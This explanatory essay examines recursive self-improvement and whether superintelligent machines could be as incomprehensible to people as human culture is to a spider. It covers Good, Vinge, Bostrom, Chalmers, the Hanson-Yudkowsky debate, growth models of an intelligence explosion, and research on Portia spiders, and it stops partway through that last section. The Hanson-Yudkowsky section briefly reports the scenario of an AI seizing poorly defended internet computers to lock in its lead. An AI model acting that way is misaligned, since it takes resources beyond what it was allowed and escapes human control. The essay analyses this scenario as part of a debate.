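# Recursive self-improvement, superintelligence, and the comparison with a spider trying to understand human culture

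## What is being claimed

A spider can spend its life in the corner of a library without any notion of what a book is. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that people could end up in a similar position, living beside machines whose ideas and projects would be as far beyond them as human culture is beyond the spider. The argument has two steps:

- Machines as good as people at designing machines would improve themselves until they were far more capable than any person.
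- People could not understand what such machines think and do.

AI could improve itself recursively without becoming incomprehensible to people, or become incomprehensible without improving itself, though writers often treat the two claims as one. Suppose self-improvement produces machines that reason just as people do, only much faster, and write all their reasoning down. People couldn't keep up, but they could still understand any page they chose to read. Or suppose no machine ever designs a better machine, but human engineers take two centuries to build a single mind whose concepts nobody else can form. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) also listed three routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI: computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the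 human brain.

Neither step includes a claim about harm. *Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence*, an essay from the Liverpool Biennial art festival, assumes that a superintelligent machine will work in ways people cannot understand, but immediately adds that it need not be unfriendly.

### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Pocket calculators and chess programs don't qualify, because each outperforms people in only one domain. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at almost everything, including creative work in science, wisdom and dealing with other people. He left open what the intellect consists of and whether it has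 conscious experience. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is more generous to groups. It separates three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* sets out in plain words:

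- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times the biological rate, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any mind or organisation now in existence. Bostrom imagines a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, that planet has 700,000 of them alive at once.
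- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in a way that extra speed or numbers would not supply. Bostrom can only gesture at an example: a mind that surpasses ours by at least as much as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's.

The spider comparison depends on the quality form of superintelligence, because a spider would still not follow an opera if it thought faster or if there were more spiders. Vinge made a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at a higher speed, and "strong superhumanity". He asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at high speed, would add up to one human insight. He also thought that most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind.

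Bostrom argues that in the long run the form of superintelligence matters little, because any of the three could in time invent the technology to build the other two. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, found this an odd conclusion to draw about minds that are merely fast. His doubt matters because, if such minds only ever think faster, self-improvement that delivers only speed never puts people in the spider's position. Bostrom's claim also covers present-day humans, provided they can eventually build a superintelligence of some kind, so it concerns what a mind can bring about and leaves open what that mind can understand.

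### Good's explosion

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) describes a machine "good enough" to design a better one, followed by an "explosion" in which people hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good thought that how the machines handled this would determine whether it led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

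Most later writers start from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, which some cite as 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. The paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early.

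Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" is close to true by definition, because a machine that beats people at everything beats them at machine design. The explosion does not follow as easily, because the definition leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how long each round would take. If each round brought half the gain of the one before, improvement would continue forever, but the total would never reach twice the first gain. Whether an explosion follows therefore depends on how the returns change from round to round, which is a question for models of growth.

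Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems make the next improvement. The word "self" is used loosely. In Jilk (2017), each system in the sequence can either alter itself or build a new one, and the result counts as a successor in both cases. A Scientific American article on the prospect mentions a system's code, data and training process as possible targets for improvement. An intelligence explosion is a form of recursive self-improvement in which each round of gains comes faster than the last. Writing in 2009 for Edge, a website where scientists and philosophers publish short essays, Bostrom described a "seed AI" that makes a smarter version of itself, which then does the same, in cycles that get shorter.

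Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary a good deal. *Superintelligence 8*, another guide to Bostrom's book, starts the recursive phase only when the seed AI has become the main force behind its own improvement, so a program that does a tenth of the engineers' work would not yet count. Jilk requires an uncontrolled explosion to sustain itself and resist early termination, much as a fission weapon must. Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself, at any pace, until it vastly outperforms humans. Muehlhauser's version would be enough for the spider comparison, because people would end up equally far behind whether the improvement took a weekend or two centuries, though the slower pace would give them much more time to respond.

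The self-improvement step also has premises of its own. In *Superintelligence*, a talk on his site Idle Words, the programmer and sceptic Maciej Cegłowski lists six premises a believer has to accept, the last of which is recursive self-improvement. The fifth is that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics. That speed must extend to learning, because the mind would have to redesign itself and move into the new design without repeating years of schooling at a human pace.

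### Vinge's wall

Vinge quoted Good's passage and thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up and will include the creation of still greater intelligences on a shorter time scale. He called the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" the Singularity, a word that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used in conversation about technical progress in general. Vinge expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

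Read strictly, this is a claim about forecasting. The models in question are the predictions people make by extending the present, and Vinge first saw them fail in his own field, science fiction, where writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". People can fail to foresee something they could easily understand. Nobody in 1800 foresaw the telephone network, for example, but a patient teacher could have explained it to someone then in an afternoon.

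Vinge clearly wanted to make the stronger claim as well. He thought the new regime would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals, and he closed with the physicist Freeman Dyson's phrase about mind that has passed "beyond the scale of our comprehension". But he did not quite stick to this claim. In the same closing pages, which *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* reproduces, he describes in some detail how strongly superhuman minds would communicate at rates far above speech and copy and merge pieces of themselves, so at least one of his models seems to still apply in the new regime.

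### Four senses of "understand"

Understanding another mind can mean predicting what it will do, checking its results, following its explanations, or reaching its ideas unaided. It is possible to do some of these without the others. For example, a decent club player might not predict that a strong chess engine will give away its queen to force checkmate four moves later, but could check afterward that the checkmate was forced.

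In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains how someone can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves. He cannot guess the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, but still expects him to beat a lesser grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot say which way the car will turn at any crossing, but is confident that it will end up at the airport. Both predictions require knowing what the other person wants and trusting that they are good at getting it.

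Surprising moves alone are weak evidence that an opponent is intelligent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is just as hard to predict, yet one can confidently expect to beat them.

The club player can, however, check the queen sacrifice by going through every legal reply and seeing that each ends in mate. This takes patience and knowledge of the rules but no insight, because the win is short and forced. If the engine had instead played a quiet pawn move for a slight edge forty moves later, she could do little more than play out many games from that position and count the results.

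She can probably also follow an explanation. When a coach shows her afterwards that the sacrifice forced her king onto a square it couldn't escape from, she understands. Commenters on the same post noted that most young grandmasters now rely heavily on engines in training, which suggests that people can make some sense of what engines do. But the explanation is the coach's reconstruction. The strongest engines judge positions with neural networks that one commenter called "basically black boxes", so a person can know why a move works without knowing how the engine chose it.

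And she would not have found the move herself, which is why she lost.

So "people could not understand a superintelligence" is at least four claims, and support for one may not extend to another. A spider presumably fails in all four ways to understand the contents of a library. Anyone who takes the comparison strictly must believe that people would also fail in all four ways, including at checking.

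Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot hold all of a chess program's possible strategies in her head, but she knows that the program will not reach out and upset the board. She can be so sure because the program can only play chess. A superintelligence is by definition not narrow in this way, so we could not rule out actions with the same confidence.

### Degree and kind

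A gap between two minds is a difference in degree if more time, memory or help would close it, and a difference in kind otherwise. The club player's gap is one of degree, at least for that queen sacrifice, because she might well work it out with a week and a notebook. Vinge's dog is meant as an example of a difference in kind. He allowed that a rewired dog brain might do better at high speed, but rewiring doesn't count as help here because it produces a different mind.

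The spider comparison is a claim about a difference in kind, which makes it hard to illustrate. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explains that a superintelligent AI would likely have options humans could not have dreamed of, so no human can give an example of one. He instead uses the analogy of ants trying to align humans with the ants' interests. Much of the argument over the understanding step relies on analogies like this, and much of its force depends on whether the animal is a fair stand-in for humans.

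A mind that differs from ours only in degree can still be impossible to keep up with in practice. Bostrom estimates that a human-like mind running a million times faster would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If reading that work took a tenth as long as doing it, a person would need a century to read one day's output, even though she could understand each page.

Some people hold more than one of the following positions. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect machine-led research to keep producing improvements until machines are far more intelligent than people. Critics expect diminishing returns, or expect slow experiments and scarce computing power to limit the pace. Defenders of cognitive closure hold that human minds can never form certain concepts, and that a far greater mind might do much of its thinking with them. Supporters of the opposing universality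 thesis hold that any mind able to create explanations can in principle understand whatever can be understood. Others deny that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could stand above people as people stand above spiders. Still others put their hopes in interpretability, which tries to read what an AI system represents and computes from its internal workings, and in formal proof, which lets a computer program check every step of a piece of mathematics even if no one can follow it.

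## The case that self-improvement would carry machines far past us

Good gave the intelligence explosion only a few lines, and the philosopher David Chalmers later tried to fill in the steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the argument out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to pick a premise to deny. He uses "AI" more narrowly than most people do, for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which is his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

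1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on forecasts for the next few years. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half.

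Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research, or lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be trivially true. So an opponent who thinks that good ideas will run out has to deny a premise rather than cite a defeater. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a reason to deny a premise, which is awkward because a shortage of computing power is one of the critics' main reasons for doubt.

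Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and if engineers can one day simulate it closely enough to reproduce a person's behaviour, the simulation will count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or that the mind does something no machine can do. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour to keep the puzzle of machine consciousness out of the argument.

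The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, since nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain simulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate simulation of a brain is only more like that brain. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010, because companies build today's leading systems with machine learning. Anyone who rejects it would have to hold that human intelligence happens to be the limit, either of how intelligent a mind can be or of how intelligent a system people can build.

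### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends most on its third premise. The first machine more intelligent than every human would exceed its designers' intelligence by some amount, δ (delta). Chalmers reasons that it could therefore design a machine at least δ more intelligent than anything they could have designed. That machine could do the same in turn, and eventually the steps would add up to AI++.

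This works only if more intelligent minds are also better designers, by a large enough margin. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations bring a hundredfold gain, which Chalmers gives as an example of what AI++ might require. If the gains instead keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

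Chalmers regards this kind of diminishing return as one of the most promising objections. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if a more intelligent machine is no better at designing machines. Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, and for perhaps a hundred steps, rather than for every possible mind or forever. This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it is still an assumption, and later critics have challenged it directly. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls the growth assumptions of both Chalmers and Bostrom scientifically implausible.

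Whether growth in intelligence looks like an explosion or a stall also depends on the scale, because equal steps on one scale can be ever smaller steps on another (a logarithmic one, for example). Chalmers replies that the scale has to match the ordinary sense of "far more intelligent", and that δ should be a ratio. He also shows that his argument can work without a measure of intelligence. It needs only some ability that machines can use to produce more of the same ability. Programming is a good candidate, because better programmers can write programs that program better still. Other abilities will also explode if they rise along with programming, which Chalmers finds more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. By Bostrom's definition, then, an explosion in programming would lead to superintelligence only if nearly every other ability rose too.

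A few years before Chalmers, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asked whether anything had ever improved itself without limit. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes half a century of learning programs that stalled at a disappointing level. Two of the most promising, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked well at first and then stopped improving. Many researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a fallacy. Hall notes that chimpanzees learn but will never build an artificial chimpanzee, however long they work at it, and that people might be able to build a machine as intelligent as themselves and still get no further.

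His best counterexample is the scientific community, which outlives its members and has no obvious upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He also suggests that the average person may fall just short of the level at which a mind can keep improving itself. A sped-up machine with an IQ of 100 might then only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might keep improving itself. The example of the scientific community is a good reason to think that research can go on for a very long time, but a weaker reason to expect it to speed up, because science has grown partly by adding more scientists.

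### What machines have that brains lack

Adding more machine scientists could be inexpensive. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists several advantages of software over brains, including that it is easier to copy, edit, and give more memory and processing power. A machine could have these advantages without having better ideas than a person.

If computers keep getting faster at their historical rate, as Hall assumed, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on equally expensive hardware would do human tasks 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

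Copying may matter even more. Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the computers used to train such a system could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. Each copy also starts with everything the original has learned, whereas a new surgeon needs years of training.

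Software is also easier to experiment on. Engineers can change one part of a program, test the new version against the old one, and keep whichever does better, which nobody can do with a living brain.

At first, these advantages may be smaller than they look from the raw numbers. Eth and Davidson point out that the first machines able to do all of a researcher's work might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Jilk argues that a system without a human-like grasp of language and concepts would also have to rediscover much of human knowledge before it could build its own successor. That is less of a worry for systems that learn from human writing.

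### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom puts the advantages and the obstacles into one relation, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how much effort each gain in intelligence takes. While people do all the work, optimization power grows only as fast as they can hire colleagues and buy computers. Once the system does most of the work on itself, each gain in its intelligence also increases the optimization power behind the next.

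How intelligence grows then depends on recalcitrance. Suppose optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

Bostrom calls the transition from human-level machines to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. His case for the faster kinds relies partly on "overhangs", which are stocks of unused computing power or readable text that a new system could exploit immediately. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* found this weak, because each stock could be used only once and people had probably used up both already. On this view,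 the case for a fast takeoff must rest on a huge increase in optimization power.

The relation is useful for sorting the arguments, but it can't settle them. Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way anyone could measure, so nobody can use the relation to calculate a takeoff time.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on small teams

If machines improve themselves quickly, many companies around the world might advance together by learning from one another, or a single project might leave everyone else behind. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

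Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to keep improving them in secret until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

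Hanson also cited a real case, that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate video conferencing, hypertext and a computer mouse to an audience that had never seen a mouse before. If anyone was in a position to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, it was Engelbart. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

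Yudkowsky answered that the loop would be much tighter. He put most weight on recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round, and on cumulative advantage, the way winning once helps a competitor win again. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse made Engelbart's engineers a little faster but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the thing that does the designing. He also thought an early lead could become permanent, because an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

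Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He also thought that coming second had become less of a disadvantage over the course of history. The first form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily.

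Engelbart's failure is good evidence about small teams of people, but weaker evidence about a program that runs as a million copies, because the copies might themselves be the large community that Hanson says is necessary. However, copies of one mind could easily miss the same things. Hanson's point about leaks bears only on who owns the superintelligence. If every laboratory copied every improvement within a month, no single project would take over, but machines everywhere could still far surpass people.

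### The feedback model

Eth and Davidson illustrate the disagreement about returns with arithmetic. They imagine a machine researcher that writes one paper a month, on a fixed number of computers. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two machine researchers. Suppose that doubling the efficiency again takes six papers. Two machines need three months for that, and if the next doubling takes eighteen papers, four machines need four and a half months. Progress continues but slows. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two machines finish in a month and a half, the next doubling is quicker still, and if the pattern held forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

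Research gets harder in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of machines doing it.

To put this in general form, let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it gets out of a fixed stock of computers. Let R be all the research that anyone has done on AI software so far. The return on research, r, is the number of times A doubles when R doubles once:

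A = R^r

Once machines do all the research, new research arrives at a rate that depends on how good they are. With suitable units,

dR/dt = A

Doubling A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But twice as much research capacity is at work on it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

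| r | Each doubling takes | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 34 months | 40 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 31 years | 1,023 years |

At r = 2, the first five doublings take about 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and the next five take six months in total. The total never passes 41 months, however many doublings there are. Nothing real can become infinitely efficient, so one of the model's assumptions has to fail before month 41.

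An older and simpler argument has the same structure. Chalmers calls it the speed explosion and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. When the designers are machines running on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which in the model means an infinite r. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete.

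In the model, an intelligence explosion happens when r is above 1 and progress slows when r is below 1, but the difference is smaller than the word "explosion" suggests. If the first doubling takes 12 months, five doublings take about four years at r = 1.2 and a little over seven at r = 0.8. In another example, from Eth and Davidson, the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

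The model also shows why Chalmers was right to worry about units. At r = 2, each doubling of A takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, but each extra unit of A takes less research than the one before. So recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make progress, rises when progress is measured in doublings and falls when it is measured in units.

Three assumptions do much of the work:

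- **Fixed hardware.** The stock of computers never grows. In practice companies would probably keep buying chips, which would speed things up.
- **Full automation.** Machines do every part of the research. If people still had to do 5% of the tasks, they could concentrate on those and give them twenty times as much attention as before, but after that their own pace would hold up the rest.
- **Constant r.** Each doubling of research brings the same number of software doublings, however advanced the software already is.

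Eth and Davidson support the equation A = R^r by noting that the cost of solar panels and transistors has fallen by a steady proportion with each doubling of the number produced, and that income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate while the number of scientists has grown faster. They admit that this evidence is indirect and that their whole analysis could be wrong if the equation has the wrong form.

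### Estimates of r

People can estimate r from human research before machines do any research themselves. The simplest method is to divide the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of software efficiency. If effort doubled every twelve months and efficiency every eight, r would be 1.5.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has made estimates of this kind with more careful statistics. Its central estimate for computer vision, which Eth and Davidson report, is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. To measure research effort, Epoch AI counted the people who had published papers on both vision and deep learning, which treats a new student and a leading scientist as equal. Its central estimates for other fields were:

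- computer chess: 0.8
- linear programming, a standard method of planning under constraints: 1.1
- learning efficiently by trial and error (reinforcement learning): 1.6
- programs that solve logic puzzles: 3.5

For language models, a preliminary Epoch AI analysis put r at least as high as for vision.

Most of these numbers are above 1, but they come from years when researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments, so some of the apparent return on research may be a return on hardware. Researchers may also have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their best guess for r to between about 0.5 and 2. Those values are the top and bottom rows of the table above, so the same progress could take anywhere from 34 months to 31 years.

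Other work leaves the range just as wide. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1. It puts a lot of probability on returns high enough for an explosion, but warns that the measures of research input and progress are very poor. More elaborate models have the same problem. A reader of the 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one of its key estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence.

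The pace also depends on how long the first doubling takes, and defenders of the argument think 12 months is too long. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months with human researchers. Their rough guess was that full automation might cut that to a month or two. If the first doubling takes two months, every time in the table shrinks to a sixth, so five doublings take under six months at r = 2, ten months at r = 1, and about five years at r = 0.5. Even the slow case is fast for governments, which may need five years to pass and enforce a law.

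The model leaves out the months that companies spend training each new system. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because more efficient software also makes training more efficient. Suppose training takes two months and becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could use part of the gain to cut training to about 20 days and the rest to train a system ten times as large. If companies shortened training each round, the delays would shrink as progress sped up. Eth and Davidson concede that this might not work, because each new system may need to be so much more capable that training it uses up the whole gain.

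### Where growth would stop

We can't tell from the initial value of r whether machines would end up slightly ahead of people or unimaginably far ahead. If r were 2 for three doublings and then fell to zero, progress would accelerate until AI software was eight times better, in a little over two years, and then stop. If r stayed at 0.5, progress would slow from the first day, but after a thousand years the software would be a thousand times better.

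r must eventually fall to zero, because the laws of physics don't allow a computer to do unlimited work with limited energy. Chalmers accepts this but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. A limit far above us doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that AI++ fall below it.

Comparing machines with brains gives one estimate of how much AI software could still improve. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. Training the largest AI systems of early 2025 took close to 10^26 operations, about a hundred times as many. If AI software could learn as efficiently as a brain, its efficiency could therefore double nearly seven more times. By the time machines can do all of AI research, training will probably take much more computing power, which would leave room for more doublings. However,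 the estimate of what a brain computes is very uncertain. The brain is also only one example of what is possible, so the real limit on efficiency could be much higher.

Software has limits too. Any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items provably needs a minimum number of comparisons, and good methods already come close to it. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of many families of algorithms over several decades. Close to half of the families saw almost no gain in efficiency on large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. If AI research is like this, self-improving machines might improve quickly at some tasks and barely at others. They could become far better than people at programming and mathematics but not much better at predicting an election, which may be hard more because the world is unpredictable than because our methods are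 poor.

Finally, the model doesn't show that machines would become as hard for us to understand as human culture is for a spider. When A doubles, the same computers do twice as much research, which could mean only that they run twice as many copies. Eth and Davidson also count new abilities, but they treat an ability as one doubling if it adds as much output as doubling the efficiency would. That is reasonable for predicting how much research gets done, but it doesn't distinguish deeper minds from more numerous ones. Ten doublings of A might mean a thousand times as many researchers of a familiar kind, or a few whose thoughts nobody could follow. The spider comparison requires deeper minds, so its defenders also need Bostrom's claim that speed or numbers would eventually produce them.

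## The spider comparison, and what spiders can do

Long before computers existed, people compared the limits of their understanding to those of animals. In the last lecture of *Pragmatism* (1907), the American philosopher William James suggested that we relate to the universe as our cats and dogs relate to human life. The pets live in our drawing rooms and libraries and take part in events they don't understand. James was writing about religion, and the comparison made him hopeful. Dogs and their owners want many of the same things, so there might be higher powers that want some of what we want.

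An early version of the spider comparison appears in *The Unexpected Universe* (1969), a book of essays by the American naturalist Loren Eiseley. Tarnmoor's *Eiseley on Spiders*, a page on a literary blog, reproduces the passage. Eiseley was looking for fossils in a gully when he met a large yellow-and-black orb spider at eye level. She could feel the wind, a raindrop or a trapped moth through the threads of her web, but could sense nothing beyond it. When Eiseley touched a thread with his pencil, the spider shook the web until it blurred, which would have entangled an insect, and then felt along her lines for something struggling. Nothing in her life had prepared her for a pencil or the man holding it. Eiseley realised that "in the world of spider I did not exist", and suggested that every creature's universe, including ours, is limited in some way.

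Urban (2015) applied the same thought to machines in *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay on his blog Wait But Why. He describes a chimpanzee that can learn what a human is and what a skyscraper is, but can never grasp that humans built the skyscraper. To the chimpanzee, anything that big is simply part of nature. Urban then draws a staircase with a different species on each step. A machine two steps above us would be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees, and he thinks we could not understand what it does even if it tried to explain. In the first part of the essay, he writes that we could no more grasp a superintelligence than a bumblebee could grasp Keynesian economics. This closely resembles the comparison with a spider and human culture, which has no clear first author.

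### Not knowing that anything is missing

If machines were only much smarter than us, we would expect them to confuse us often. The spider comparison adds the possibility that they wouldn't confuse us at all, because we would take whatever they did for something familiar, as the chimpanzee takes the skyscraper for a kind of cliff. A student who walks into the wrong physics lecture knows she is lost, because she can see symbols she can't read, and she can ask about them. The spider in the library doesn't notice that there is anything to understand, because it treats the books only as good places to attach a web.

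The comparison is therefore hard to test by observing the world around us. Our feeling that we understand the world reasonably well is not evidence for or against it, since we would feel that way whether or not we were missing nearly everything.

We can also wonder whether we are in the spider's position, which the spider can't do. Wondering lets us notice when something needs explaining, even though it doesn't supply the missing concepts. For example, we could notice that a machine-designed drug cures a disease by no mechanism anyone can find. Eiseley's spider could not notice that the pencil needed explaining.

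Some writers who use animal comparisons claim less than this. Conitzer says our concepts would be "an awkward fit at best" for the options open to a superintelligence, but an awkward fit can still be useful. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how alien the minds of language models might be, distinguishes scientific hypotheses that no human would have thought of, but that people could still test and use, from concepts that people can't represent at all. The spider comparison requires concepts of the second kind.

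### The argument in steps

An argument by analogy starts from two cases that are alike in some ways and concludes that they are alike in a further way. Written out, the spider comparison is:

1. Spiders live among the products of human culture, but they don't understand them and don't know that there is anything to understand.
2. They are in this position because their minds fall short of ours in some respect.
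3. Our minds would fall short of a superintelligence in the same respect, and by a large enough margin to have the same effect.
4. So we would not understand what a superintelligence thinks and makes, and we would not know that there was anything to understand.

The argument depends on what "some respect" stands for. Filling in "intelligence" makes all the premises sound plausible, but it doesn't specify what the spider lacks. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an irritated essay about AI podcasts from Notes from the Circus, makes the same complaint about animal comparisons in general. The essay says the host should ask which properties of the animal are supposed to carry over, and how anyone established them. If the guest can only answer that the software will be much smarter, intelligence is still undefined.

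Urban's staircase supports the third premise only if the steps correspond to something real. He drew it as an illustration and didn't base the height of each step on a measurement. The first two premises, though, are about spiders, and biologists have studied what spiders can and can't do.

### Experiments on jumping spiders

Much of this research is on *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders from Africa, Asia and Australia that prefers to eat other spiders. *Portia* often hunts by walking onto another spider's web and plucking the silk, sometimes imitating a trapped insect. It tries different signals and repeats the ones that get the right response. The 2017 paper *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* describes one species that waits until its victim is busy wrapping an insect before crossing the web to attack.

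Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, review the main experiments, several of which they ran themselves. In one, a spider stood on top of a tower from which it could see two boxes, one containing dead prey spiders and the other pieces of leaf. A raised walkway led to each box. The boxes were too far away to jump to, and the apparatus stood in a tray of water, which *Portia* avoids. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down the tower, walk away from the prey to the start of the correct walkway, and follow it to the end. Once the spider had left the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes, so the spider could no longer use the sight of the prey to find its way. Each spider had a single trial and no practice. In total, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one.

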